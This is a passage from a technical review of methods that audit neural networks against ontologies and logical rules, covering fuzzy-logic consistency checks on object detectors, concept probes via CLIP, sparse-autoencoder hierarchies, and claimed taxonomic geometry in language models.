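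For language models, Helff and colleagues come closest to doing this. They use thresholds to turn SAE features from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B into propositions, then apply user-written rules, such as that Bridge, San Francisco and USA together imply Golden Gate Bridge. They can then steer the model toward the conclusions. On a test of multi-step deduction, this raised Llama's accuracy from about 51% to 95%, though the rule engine did the deduction, using rules from each problem's text. The method derives new propositions, but its main description doesn't include a check for contradictions.

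They also used SAE features to detect unsafe text in 14 categories. Balanced accuracy averaged 73% with one feature per concept and 83% with a small decision tree over several features, compared with 50% for guessing. These error rates suggest that many apparent violations in an audit would be detection errors.

In *OCCAM*, Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026) run a standard reasoner, HermiT, on an ontology about image classifiers. They build the ontology by removing objects from pictures and measuring how far the classifier's confidence drops, without using activations. The reasoner checks that the records are of the right type, for instance that an edited picture still counts as an image. It doesn't check whether the classifier's concepts are coherent. *Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology* (2026) applies HermiT to the schema of a language-model agent, where it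 can catch mistakes such as making Restaurant a subclass of City.

*Neuro-symbolic learning over OWL 2 DL via consequence-based compilation to differentiable circuits* (2026) describes a program that converts an ontology into a circuit. The circuit scores how consistent a network's predictions are with the ontology. This score is a training signal, but the circuit could probably score an already trained network too.

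## What have constraint checks found in image networks?

Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) came closest to a working audit of an image network in an early paper, *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*. They tested whether two object detectors obey the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person. To do this, they read human concepts out of the networks' inner layers and measured how badly those concepts break the rule. They used only this one hand-written rule, so they needed neither an ontology nor a reasoner.

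The motivation for these checks came from automated driving. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, points out that many safety requirements relate everyday concepts, as in "eyes usually belong to an obstacle", but a detector outputs only a few classes. A detector that draws boxes around people has no output for eyes or legs. If its inner layers represent a leg but it outputs no person, it may be missing a partly hidden pedestrian.

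### One rule and two detectors

The detectors were Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1, which is about a third of the size of Mask R-CNN. Both were pretrained on COCO, a large collection of labeled everyday photographs. Schwalbe and colleagues attached probes for five body parts (eye, arm, wrist, leg and ankle) to inner layers and, like de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite with their mapping networks, left the main network unchanged. Each probe outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every position in the image. COCO marks people's joints but doesn't outline their limbs, so the training masks were circles around the joints and lines between them.

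Every pixel inside a predicted person box received that box's confidence score as its "person" score, rather than a score from a probe. The check therefore compares inner representations with outputs, and a violation means that an inner layer seems to contain a limb where the final output has no person.

For a pixel p, the rule is

IsBodyPart(p) → IsPartOfAPerson(p)

where IsBodyPart(p) means that p shows an eye, an arm, a wrist, a leg or an ankle. In the general version, p is part of a person if there is a person at some pixel close to p. In description logic this would be BodyPart ⊑ ∃closeTo.Person. The main experiments saved memory by requiring the person at p itself, which turns the rule into a plain subsumption between two sets of pixels.

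The probes were weak, with scores on the overlap measure used in network dissection ranging from 0.12 (wrist) to 0.42 (eye) on Mask R-CNN and from 0.06 (ankle) to 0.30 (eye) on EfficientDet. A score of 0.06 means that the probe and the annotation agree on only 6% of the pixels that either of them marks as ankle. The crude masks may explain some of the low scores, since they mark an ankle with a circle around the joint instead of the ankle's outline.

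### Implications that are partly true

Fuzzy logic lets a statement be true to any degree from 0 to 1, so a probe's output can serve directly as a truth value. All three standard versions give "not a" the value 1 − a, but they use different formulas for "or" and "and":

| Logic | a or b | a and b | not a, or b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | max(a, b) | min(a, b) | max(1 − a, b) |
| Product | a + b − a · b | a · b | 1 − a + a · b |
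| Łukasiewicz | min(1, a + b) | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, 1 − a + b) |

The last column shows the *strong implication*, which treats "if a then b" as "not a, or b". For comparison, Schwalbe and colleagues also used ordinary Boolean logic, where a value counts as true if it reaches a threshold (0.5 by default) and false otherwise.

Take a pixel where "body part" has the value 0.8 and "person" has 0.3. The rule's truth value is then

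- Łukasiewicz: 1 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5
- Gödel: max(0.2, 0.3) = 0.3
- Product: 1 − 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44
- Boolean: false, because 0.8 counts as true and 0.3 as false.

The logics differ more when the values are close. With 0.51 for "body part" and 0.49 for "person", Boolean logic still gives false, the same result as for a clear violation, while Łukasiewicz logic gives 0.98, product logic 0.74 and Gödel logic 0.49.

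The choice of "or" also matters, because it determines how the five probes' outputs combine. If each probe outputs 0.1 on a patch of wall, the value of "body part" there is 0.1 in Gödel logic, 0.41 in product logic and 0.5 in Łukasiewicz logic. In product and Łukasiewicz logic, faint noise in several probes can add up to a false detection of a body part.

Fuzzy logic has a second kind of implication, the *residuated* one, which is fully true whenever b is at least as true as a. When both values are near zero, it can be low even though neither concept is really present. For a background pixel with 0.02 for "body part" and 0.01 for "person", it is b/a = 0.5 in product logic and 0.01 in Gödel logic, while the strong implication is 0.98 in both. In preliminary tests the residuated version caused many false alarms, so Schwalbe and colleagues used the strong one.

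### Finding missed people

The rule's truth value, averaged over all pixels of the COCO validation images, was about 0.99 for Mask R-CNN and 0.98 for EfficientDet. Schwalbe and colleagues call this average the global consistency score.

They then tested whether breaches of the rule reveal people the detector missed. They counted an image as faulty if at least half the pixels in any 33-by-33-pixel window belonged to an annotated person but not to a predicted one. The AUC in the table is the probability that a random faulty image triggers a stronger alarm than a random non-faulty one, so guessing scores 0.5.

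| | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet D1 |
|---|---|---|
| Global consistency (product logic) | 0.992 | 0.982 |
| AUC, Boolean | 0.619 | 0.671 |
| AUC, best fuzzy version | 0.632 | 0.696 |
| F1 at the default alarm threshold, Boolean | 0.146 | 0.421 |
| F1 at the default alarm threshold, best fuzzy version | 0.295 | 0.592 |
| F1 at the best threshold, any version | 0.466 | 0.755 |

Fuzzy logic improved F1 a lot at the default threshold, but only a little once the threshold was tuned. On EfficientDet, Boolean logic then reached 0.749, against 0.755 for the best fuzzy version. Calibration, which adjusts a probe so that, for example, about 80% of the pixels it scores 0.8 show the body part, helped even less. With Łukasiewicz logic, it raised the AUC from 0.690 to 0.695 on EfficientDet and made no difference on Mask R-CNN.

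The tuned F1 scores make the monitors look better than they are, since even the best one scores hardly higher than a monitor that flags every image. If a share s of the images is faulty, flagging every image gives an F1 of 2s/(1 + s). Schwalbe and colleagues report a share of 27.7%, which fits the Mask R-CNN results and would give an F1 of 0.43. EfficientDet misses more people, and its scores fit a share of roughly 60%, which would give 0.75.

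The strongest alarms are more useful. On EfficientDet, one can set the threshold so that at least 95% of the flagged images are faulty and still catch at least a tenth of all faulty images. That is good enough for choosing images to inspect by hand, but a car would also need warnings about the faulty images this threshold misses.

Schwalbe and colleagues also tried a converse rule, that a person should have a body part, to detect boxes drawn where there was no person. The AUC was about 0.93 for Mask R-CNN and reached 0.99 for EfficientDet. But such boxes were rare (1.6% and 0.03% of predictions), and even at the best threshold F1 was only 0.25 and 0.12.

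### Why a score of 0.99 is compatible with many errors

An implication is true wherever its "if" part is false. A pixel of sky contains no body part, so it satisfies the rule perfectly, as do most pixels in most photographs. EfficientDet works on images of 640 by 640 pixels, or 409,600 in total. If it misses a pedestrian whose visible arms and legs cover 4,096 of those pixels, and the rule is completely false at every one, the image still scores 0.99.

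The degree of BodyPart ⊑ Person avoids this problem because it counts only the body-part pixels, and here it would be 0.

In Łukasiewicz logic, Mask R-CNN's score falls short of 1 by 0.008 and EfficientDet's by 0.019, more than twice as much. EfficientDet scored worse under every formulation of the rule tested. But its probes were also weaker, so some of the difference may come from probes that respond to things other than limbs.

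The network can miss a person without breaking the rule. If only a torso is visible, the five probes have nothing to detect. If limbs are visible but the inner layers miss them too, the "if" part is false and the rule holds. The check can only find errors where the inner layers and the output disagree, so a network passes when both miss a pedestrian.

### What the lowest scores looked like

Schwalbe and colleagues inspected the images with the lowest consistency, this time ignoring pixels with negligible alarm values so that the background couldn't hide the breaches. Mask R-CNN sometimes drew too small a box when an object, or the person's own limbs, split the visible body into pieces. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden, for instance by the edge of the image. These weaknesses suggest which training images to add.

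Other breaches are less clearly the detector's fault. In Mask R-CNN, the features of people seemed to be confused with those of animals and puppets. If an arm probe fires on a puppet and the detector correctly outputs no person, the rule is still broken. Every image used to train a probe contained that probe's body part, so the probes had few chances to learn what isn't a human arm. Low resolution also causes breaches, because an enlarged arm mask can extend past the edge of a correct person box.

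### Monitoring a network while it runs

Once the probes are trained, the check needs no labels and little computation beyond the network's normal run. It can therefore serve as a runtime monitor that raises an alarm while the network is in use and marks the suspicious part of the image.

Other monitors examine only outputs. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a 2024 survey, describes one that flags objects that keep appearing and disappearing between video frames and another that translates the official highway code into logical assertions. These monitors avoid the errors of weak probes, but they can't use evidence, such as a leg, that appears only in the network's inner layers.

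### Borrowing concepts from a vision-language model

Probes need labeled examples of each concept. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) avoided the need for labels in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* by taking concepts from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, which turns both into vectors in the same space. To get a direction for "metallic", the researchers averaged the vectors of several captions about metallic objects. An image counts as more metallic the closer its vector is to that direction.

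Mangal and colleagues tested a ResNet18 network that sorts pictures into ten classes such as truck, car and frog. They fitted a linear map from its inner vectors to CLIP's, so their method tests the network's inner representations only through a second model. The map explained about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors. For some pictures, the mapped vector led to a different class than CLIP's own vector did.

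Their specification language, Con_spec, compares concepts with each other:

predict(truck) → wheels > ears

Whenever the network outputs "truck", its inner vector should be closer to "wheels" than to "ears". This comparison needs no threshold, but it is a weaker claim than "trucks have wheels", because an image can resemble wheels more than ears without resembling either much. Mangal and colleagues derived 522 such comparisons from annotations of 18 attributes. They counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training pictures had it. When the network output that class, its inner vector was supposed to be closer to each relevant attribute than to each irrelevant one.

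They checked the specifications with a solver that, like a tableau algorithm, searches for counterexamples. A counterexample here is an inner vector that the network classifies as a truck but that is closer to "ears". The solver covers a whole region of possible vectors, while a count over test pictures covers only the vectors those pictures produce. To define the region for trucks, they recorded the lowest and highest value of each of the 512 coordinates over pictures classified as trucks, and allowed every combination of values within those ranges.

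Mangal and colleagues tested only comparisons that held for over 95% of training pictures, yet these held throughout a region only if the region was small. Of eleven smaller regions for trucks, two had no violations, but each of those contained only a single vector. The researchers attributed many of the violations to noise, since a region contains combinations of coordinates that no real photograph would produce. An auditor therefore has to find out whether any picture leads to a solver's counterexample before treating it as evidence of a fault.

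Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, used the same kind of map to locate errors. When ResNet18 misclassified a picture that CLIP got right, they mapped ResNet18's inner vector into CLIP's space and classified it there. They attributed the error to the layers that had produced the vector if the result was still wrong, and to the final layer, which turns the vector into a class, if it was right. By this test, about 60% of ordinary misclassifications came from the final layer, while 90% of the errors caused by adversarial perturbations (tiny changes designed to fool a network) came from earlier layers. If the diagnosis is right, an audit of inner concepts alone would miss most of the ordinary errors.

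Hu and colleagues also built a runtime monitor. It records which comparisons hold for a new picture and checks whether that pattern is more like those of correctly or incorrectly classified pictures. It detected misclassifications and adversarial inputs with about 80% accuracy. The monitor tests inner representations, but it learns from data what a normal pattern looks like and doesn't require any particular human-written rule to hold.

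### Do learned features follow the ImageNet hierarchy?

ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, takes its classes from WordNet, a database that links each noun to broader ones. Researchers can use these existing links as subclass axioms, such as "every Pembroke corgi is a corgi" and "every corgi is a dog."

*Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, a 2017 study, examined the outputs of image classifiers. The classifiers tended to confuse classes within the same WordNet group, even though their training had not used the hierarchy. One explanation is that related things often look alike, so a network can reproduce much of a taxonomy from appearance alone.

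Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on the internal representations from each of the 40 layers of DINOv2, an image model that learned without labels. For each SAE feature, they listed the ImageNet classes that activate it and found the narrowest WordNet concept containing them all. The feature's *coverage* is the fraction of that concept's ImageNet classes that activate the feature.

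A feature in layer 24 responded to seven kinds of bird and had a coverage of 0.119, so the narrowest concept that included all seven contained about 59 classes. Most other features in that layer responded either to a single class or to many unrelated ones. Layer 36 had 90 features that responded to more than one class and had a coverage of exactly 1. They matched groups such as whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. The paper's discussion mentions stronger alignment in early layers, but these results suggest it is stronger in later ones.

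Ninety features are under 1% of the 12,288 in that SAE, though coverage may undercount good matches. If a feature responds to all 59 birds and also to one kind of truck, the narrowest shared concept might contain nearly all of the 1,000 classes, which would lower coverage to about 0.06. But small groups are easy to cover completely. Coverage also relates a feature only to ImageNet's labels, not to other features, so it can show that a whale feature responds to orcas but not whether that feature is active whenever an orca feature is. Whales and warships each have a distinctive look, so the matches don't show that the model has learned anything beyond appearance.

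Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, extracted a hierarchy from CLIP's inner vectors for class names. They merged the nearest vectors step by step into a tree, then labeled each branching point with a concept from an existing ontology. On the ten classes of the image dataset CIFAR-10, the hierarchy from a large version of CLIP matched human expectations with 92% accuracy and the one from a smaller version with 46%, although the large version also had a better-worded prompt. Such trees can expose classes grouped by the wrong property, such as animals grouped together because their photographs have similar backgrounds. But separate branches of a tree share no members, so this method could never find a class that is both a mammal and a fish.

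Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, looked for relations between the features themselves in CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4. They placed one feature under another if the broader one was active in at least 90% of cases where the narrower one was, giving more weight to strong activations. This is close to accepting A ⊑ B when its degree is at least 0.9, so the selected pairs should have high degrees. The method doesn't measure how many of the subsumptions people would expect are missing.

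With a standard SAE on CLIP, about a third of the 6,144 features fit into the hierarchy. Most types of SAE produced little more than two levels. The hierarchies were often sensible, with roosters and hens under chickens and chickens under birds, but angels also appeared under birds, probably because of their wings. The feature "pool" had swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables under it. Grandien and colleagues trace this to CLIP's training on captions, which use the same word for all of them. If an auditor matched that feature to an ontology with the axiom Pool ⊑ BodyOfWater, the reasoner would conclude that billiard tables are bodies of water.

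One type of SAE has the hierarchy built in, so its broader and narrower features are consistently active together. An auditor can't treat co-activation as evidence of a learned relation if the extraction tool guarantees it. The narrower features also often had no recognizable meaning.

### Taxonomic consistency in answers

Most recent tests of vision-language models that answer questions about pictures examine only their outputs. *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (2026) notes that open models often get the middle levels of a taxonomy wrong even when the finest label is right. For example, a model might recognize a bottlenose dolphin but call it a fish. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) attributes open models' difficulties with hierarchical recognition to their language component.

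Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, score free-text answers by their place in a taxonomy. If the picture shows a Norway spruce, "conifer" is correct but unspecific, and they score correctness and specificity separately. Their measures assess the accuracy of each answer, so a model can score well and still contradict itself when asked about the same tree at another level of the taxonomy.

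Training a model on the taxonomy itself can reduce such contradictions. *Hierarchy-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a method for doing this, which made a model's classifications more consistent across levels. But if the model then passes a check against the same taxonomy, the result is weaker evidence of what it would have learned from pictures alone.

In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compared the outputs and internal representations of language models trained only on text with those of counterparts also trained on images. The counterparts often did better on text-only questions that required taxonomic knowledge, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in the knowledge itself. They did differ in how they represented questions whose concepts are taxonomically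 related, compared with questions whose concepts aren't. Better answers to taxonomic questions therefore don't prove that a model has better taxonomic knowledge.

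## Is "is a kind of" encoded in the geometry of language models?

The image studies mostly compared sets of inputs, such as the pictures that activate a chicken feature and those that activate a bird feature. Some researchers who study language models instead look for taxonomy in the angles between vectors. If "every mammal is an animal" produced a recognizable angle between a mammal vector and an animal vector, an auditor could detect subsumption without collecting test inputs.

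Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) claim in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that such an angle exists and is a right angle.

### Concepts as vectors

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its final layer turns the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x). Each token y in the vocabulary also has a fixed vector γ(y), its *unembedding vector*. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)), so the log-odds between two tokens are

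log P(y₁ | x) / P(y₀ | x) = λ(x) · (γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)).

Park and colleagues treat a concept as a set of tokens. For example, Y(mammal) contains tokens such as "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". Mammal is subordinate to animal if Y(mammal) is a subset of Y(animal). This is subsumption in the description-logic sense, with the vocabulary as the domain.

A vector ℓ_animal represents "animal" if adding it to the text's vector makes animal words more likely without changing the odds between any two animal words. Adding it changes the log-odds between "dog" and "cat" by ℓ_animal · (γ(dog) − γ(cat)), so this product must be zero. The same holds for any two animal words, so they all have the same dot product with ℓ_animal. With a suitable choice of origin, every other word has a dot product of zero. Park and colleagues then scale the vector so that the animal words' shared dot product equals the vector's squared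 length.

The right angle follows from the same requirement. The difference ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal separates mammals from other animals, and a push toward "animal" shouldn't affect that contrast, so

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0.

The mammal vector is thus the animal vector plus a vector perpendicular to it. By similar reasoning, ℓ_animal is perpendicular to ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal. A category with several values, such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish}, forms a polytope, a solid with one corner per value.

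"Perpendicular" has no fixed meaning yet, because one can stretch the space of token vectors and compensate in the space of text vectors without changing any prediction. Park and colleagues settle on one set of coordinates by *whitening* the token vectors:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

This transformation subtracts the average token vector and rescales the result so that the vocabulary spreads equally in every direction. Without the rescaling, the right angles disappeared.

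### The WordNet test

Park and colleagues took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. For each category, they searched for a direction on which its words have nearly the same projection, far from zero. They then measured the cosine between ℓ_child − ℓ_parent and ℓ_parent, which is 0 when the two are perpendicular. The cosine was close to 0 throughout the hierarchy, and Llama-3-8B gave similar results.

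They also tested the vectors on new words by estimating each vector from 70% of a category's words and projecting the other 30% onto it, on a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0. The held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. This is good evidence that the token vectors carry information about category membership, but the word lists include plurals and capitalized forms. A high score for "dog" shows little generalization if "dogs" helped to estimate the mammal vector.

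Another test added the plant-to-animal direction to the text's vector. On average, this raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.13 and lowered the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words by only 0.06. But the reptile-mammal change had a standard deviation of 1.22, so for many individual pairs the odds changed by a factor of three or more. Each change is a dot product between the estimated direction and the token vectors, so it would be the same for any text and is weak evidence about how the model processes text.

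### Bleggs and rubes

Critics objected that the same right angles appear where there is no taxonomy to find. They ran the published code on lists of random objects, on words for joy and sadness, and on a vocabulary with random numbers in place of the trained vectors, and got the same pattern each time.

A vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, shows why. Suppose the model has at least six dimensions and whitening has made the six token vectors perpendicular to each other, each with length 1. In an invented taxonomy, tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", and d, e and f are "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip".

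The blegg vector needs the same dot product with a, b and c, and zero with the rest, and the shared value must equal its squared length. The average of the three tokens fits:

ℓ_blegg = (a + b + c)/3, ℓ_rube = (d + e + f)/3, ℓ_lant = a, ℓ_nant = b

The predicted right angles all follow:

- ℓ_blegg · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0
- ℓ_blegg · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_nant) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0
- (ℓ_blegg − ℓ_rube) · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_nant) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

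The scaling matters because the first product would be 1 − 3 = −2 with the plain sum a + b + c. Subtracting the average also tilts the six vectors slightly away from each other, giving each pair a cosine of −1/5, but all three products remain zero. Any other way of sorting the letters into nested groups would also work.

Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all its token vectors perpendicular. But random directions in a space with that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, with a typical cosine of about 1/√2048, or 0.02. The polytopes are no more informative, because four random points there practically always form a tetrahedron.

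The objection about joy and sadness seems weaker. Under Park and colleagues' definition, a joy word lies outside "sadness" and should have a dot product of zero with the "sadness" vector, so the critics should have expected the perpendicular directions they found, not opposite ones. But words for furniture should also have a dot product of zero with that vector, so an auditor can't use this measure to distinguish an opposite from something unrelated.

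### What survives the shuffle

Park and colleagues had noticed part of the problem. As a control, they shuffled the vectors among the words, so that "mammal" became a list of random vectors still contained in the list for "animal", and the right angles remained. They explain this in their appendix with essentially the blegg calculation for longer lists. If the child's words are among the parent's, averages of random vectors give a product close to zero.

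They therefore repeated the test using a random 70% of each category's words, chosen separately for parent and child, so some mammal words were missing from the animal list. The cosine now fell to around −0.2 with shuffled vectors but stayed near 0 with the real ones.

The drop is about as large as expected. For averages of random vectors, the cosine is roughly −0.3/√(r − 0.4), where r is the number of words in the parent category divided by the number in the child category. This gives −0.24 for r = 2 and −0.16 for r = 4. The real vectors don't show this drop, probably because words for mammals have similar vectors, so leaving out 30% of them barely changes the average.

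This control answers the critics, since nonsense categories and random weights should fail it. But it detects only that words in a category cluster together. It would be very unlikely to catch a misplaced word such as "dolphin", because a few odd words hardly affect an average over a long list, and categories with fewer than 50 words weren't tested.

The clearest sign of learned structure is that the trained model's vectors for sibling categories, mammal and bird, point in similar directions, while after shuffling they are nearly perpendicular. Nested word lists can't explain this, because the mammal and bird lists have no words in common. But similarity alone can't represent subsumption, because similarity is symmetric and subsumption isn't. It also doesn't rule out disjointness, since no animal is both a mammal and a bird.

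### An explanation from word co-occurrence

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer an explanation for the clustering. They counted how often pairs of nouns appear within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia, after removing everything except WordNet nouns, and computed

M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)).

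P(i, j) is the observed frequency of the pair, and P(i)P(j) is the frequency expected if the words were independent. On average, M decreases with the number of steps d between two words in the WordNet hierarchy, roughly as 1.967 · e^(−1.235d). This gives 0.57 for parent and child, 0.17 for siblings and 0.05 for words three steps apart.

Word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors only from neighboring words, approximately extracts this table's leading eigenvectors, which are its main directions of variation. Nava and Wyart proved that if M is positive, depends only on distance and decreases with it, these directions follow the branches of a symmetrical tree, from coarse to fine.

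Suppose a hierarchy has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, "flower" and "tree" below "plant", and "bird" and "fish" below "animal". One direction contrasts "bird" with "fish" and gives every other word a value of zero, since each is equally far from both. Another contrasts the whole plant branch with the animal branch. With the fitted formula, the broad contrast has an eigenvalue of 2.71 and the narrow one 1.80, so the broad one accounts for more of the variation.

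Gemma-2B's token vectors fit these predictions better than shuffled vectors did on sampled trees of 15 words, even when the shuffle only rearranged the 15 vectors within a tree. The fit was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama.

Nava and Wyart then built word vectors directly from the formula, without any language model, and ran Park and colleagues' test on them with the 70% lists. The cosines were again close to zero, with more spread. The formula uses only distances, and the distance between "bird" and "animal" is the same in both directions. A pattern that looks like inheritance from parent to child can therefore come from a symmetric measure of association.

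Gemma may still have learned the taxonomy, since word statistics reflect it and a model could learn it from them. But the right angles are no longer evidence that the model has a special mechanism for "is a kind of".

The theory also describes only averages, but the deviations from them matter most in an audit. For example, "dolphin" probably appears near "fish" and "sea" more often than near "cow". If a model's geometry closely followed word co-occurrence, it would get cases like this wrong.

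### Right angles in 44 models

In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found the same right angle far more widely. They studied every layer of 25 vision models and 19 language models, whereas Park and colleagues' method applies only to the last layer. They represented each concept by the average whitened vector of its members. Parent and child vectors had a cosine of about 0.72. The difference between the child and parent vectors was, on average, perpendicular to the parent vector, and these differences had a cosine of about −0.30 between two siblings.

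Averaging alone could produce much of this. If a parent category consists of exactly the members of its children, its vector is a weighted average of theirs. The differences between children and parent, weighted by each child's size, then add up to zero, and so do their weighted dot products with the parent, whatever the vectors are. For the same reason, the differences must point away from each other on average. With four children of equal size and differences of equal length, the average cosine between two siblings' differences is −1/3.

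As a control, Shang and colleagues replaced the parent with a random unrelated concept, and the cosine changed from 0.00 to −0.71. But any two perpendicular vectors of equal length would give −0.71. If u and v are such vectors, (u − v) · v = −|v|², and dividing by the lengths of u − v and v gives −1/√2. The control shows that a parent is more closely related to its child than a random concept is. A blegg is also more closely related to a lant than a random concept is, so a made-up hierarchy would pass this control. Park and colleagues and Nava and Wyart also used random parents as a control, with the same weakness.

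The comparison between models is more informative. Shang and colleagues rotated one model's space to best match another's, then checked whether the step from "cat" to "dog", for example, points the same way in both. The average cosine was 0.91 between language models, 0.73 between vision models, and 0.49 between a vision model and a language model. Untrained networks score near zero on this kind of comparison, so training leads different models to similar arrangements of concepts. However, the concept pairs were random, and most had nothing to do with subsumption. Models trained on similar text could also share mistakes.

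### The lattice hypothesis

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, defines concepts by their attributes instead of by lists of words. The idea comes from *formal concept analysis*, a branch of mathematics that starts from a table of objects and attributes:

| | has feathers | flies | swims |
|---|---|---|---|
| eagle | yes | yes | no |
| penguin | yes | no | yes |
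| dolphin | no | no | yes |

A *formal concept* pairs a set of objects with a set of attributes, where the attributes are all the ones the objects share and the objects are all the ones that have every attribute in the set. For example, {eagle, penguin} with {has feathers} is a formal concept, but {dolphin} with {swims} is not, because penguins also swim. This table has six formal concepts, including one that contains every object and one that contains none. They form a *lattice* when ordered by inclusion of their object sets, meaning that any two have a most general concept below both (their *meet*) and a most specific concept above both (their *join*).

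To find such a table inside a language model, Xiong assigns each attribute m a direction d_m and a threshold τ_m. An object with vector v has the attribute if v · d_m ≥ τ_m, so the objects with that attribute lie in a *half-space*, the region on one side of a flat boundary. A concept is the region where several half-spaces overlap. In description logic, this corresponds to defining concepts with ⊓ alone, such as Bird as HasFeathers ⊓ LaysEggs. Adding an attribute can only shrink the region, so if the attributes that define Eagle include all those that define Bird, then Eagle ⊑ Bird.

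Xiong proves that the concepts obtained in this way form a lattice. The theorem is correct, but it is not evidence about language models, because every table of objects and attributes yields a lattice. Filling in the nine cells above by coin toss would also yield one. The proof does not use the model after the thresholds have produced a table of yes and no, and Xiong describes the rest in the outline as "a standard FCA result".

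The experiments are what could support the hypothesis. For each concept A, Xiong computes a profile π_A, which lists how strongly A's vector projects onto each attribute direction, scaled so that the squares add up to 1. The score for "A is a kind of B" is

Inclusion(A ⊑ B) = Σ φ(π_B(m)) · σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m)),

where φ(x) = log(1 + eˣ), σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and the sums run over all attributes. The φ term gives more weight to attributes that B has strongly, and the σ term measures how far A has them too.

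With the scaling, this score says less about direction than it appears to. The animal test used 100 attributes, so a typical profile entry is about 0.1 in size. For entries this small, the formula is approximately

½ + mean(π_A)/4 + cov(π_A, π_B)/(8 ln 2).

The covariance measures how similar the two profiles are, so it is the same for A ⊑ B and B ⊑ A. Only the average of A's profile distinguishes the two directions, and it doesn't depend on B's attributes. The score is therefore roughly a measure of similarity plus a tendency to treat the concept with more attributes as the narrower one. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it doesn't check whether A has the attributes that B requires.

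Xiong tested how well the score recovers WordNet's subsumptions in three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B) on animals, plants, food, events and cognition:

| Attribute directions | Range of F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Fitted to separate objects with and without the attribute | 57.1–77.1 |
| Baseline using simple averages | 50.6–66.7 |
| Random | 33.3–50.6 |

The fitted directions did best in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and subject. The exception is Mistral on plants, where they scored 57.1% and the averages scored 60.5%. The lowest random scores have a precision of 25% and a recall of 50%. They seem to come from giving every pair the same answer, which would produce those figures if half the pairs are true subsumptions and the scores are averaged over "yes" and "no". Guessing should therefore score about 50%, and the weakest fitted result isn't far above that. The best results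 are far above 50%, but similarity alone might be enough to reach them if the false pairs were mostly unrelated concepts.

WordNet doesn't list attributes, so Xiong had GPT-4o, another language model, choose them and decide which objects have which. For animals, GPT-4o labeled 7,342 objects. The fitted directions reproduced its labels with an F1 between about 70% and 83%, but GPT-4o and the tested model learned from similar text, and a mistake they share about penguins would count as a success. The subsumptions are more independent because they come from WordNet, although the directions used to recover them still depend on GPT-4o's labels.

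The half-space model also has trouble with disjointness. Nothing is both a horse and a zebra, so the meet of "horse" and "zebra" should be empty, but the method ranks candidates and always returns something. In Xiong's examples, the concepts closest to that meet include "pony" and "stallion". Those closest to the meet of "cat" and "lion" include "kitten" and "tiger", though this meet should also be empty if "cat" means a house cat.

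There is also a geometric reason to expect this. One condition for the simplest form of Xiong's model is that the attribute directions are linearly independent. If they are, some vector satisfies every attribute at once. The regions for Mammal and Fish then overlap whatever attributes define them, so Mammal ⊓ Fish ⊑ ⊥ can hold only among the objects in the table.

### Ontologies as strings of bits

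Miyashita (2026), in *Controlling Logical Collapse in LLMs via Algebraic Ontology Projection over 𝔽₂*, makes the boldest claim, that language models encode ontological relations in a form one can verify algebraically. The method trains a small two-layer network to turn a model's activations for a concept into a string of bits. With ⊙ for the bitwise "and", the relations are:

- A is a B: a ⊙ b = a
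- A has part P: p ⊙ a = p
- A is not a B: a ⊙ b = 0

Miyashita trained the network on 42 concept pairs (15 for "is a", 12 for "has a" and 15 for negation). The reported accuracy on new "is a" pairs was 93.33% at best and 86.67% for several model families.

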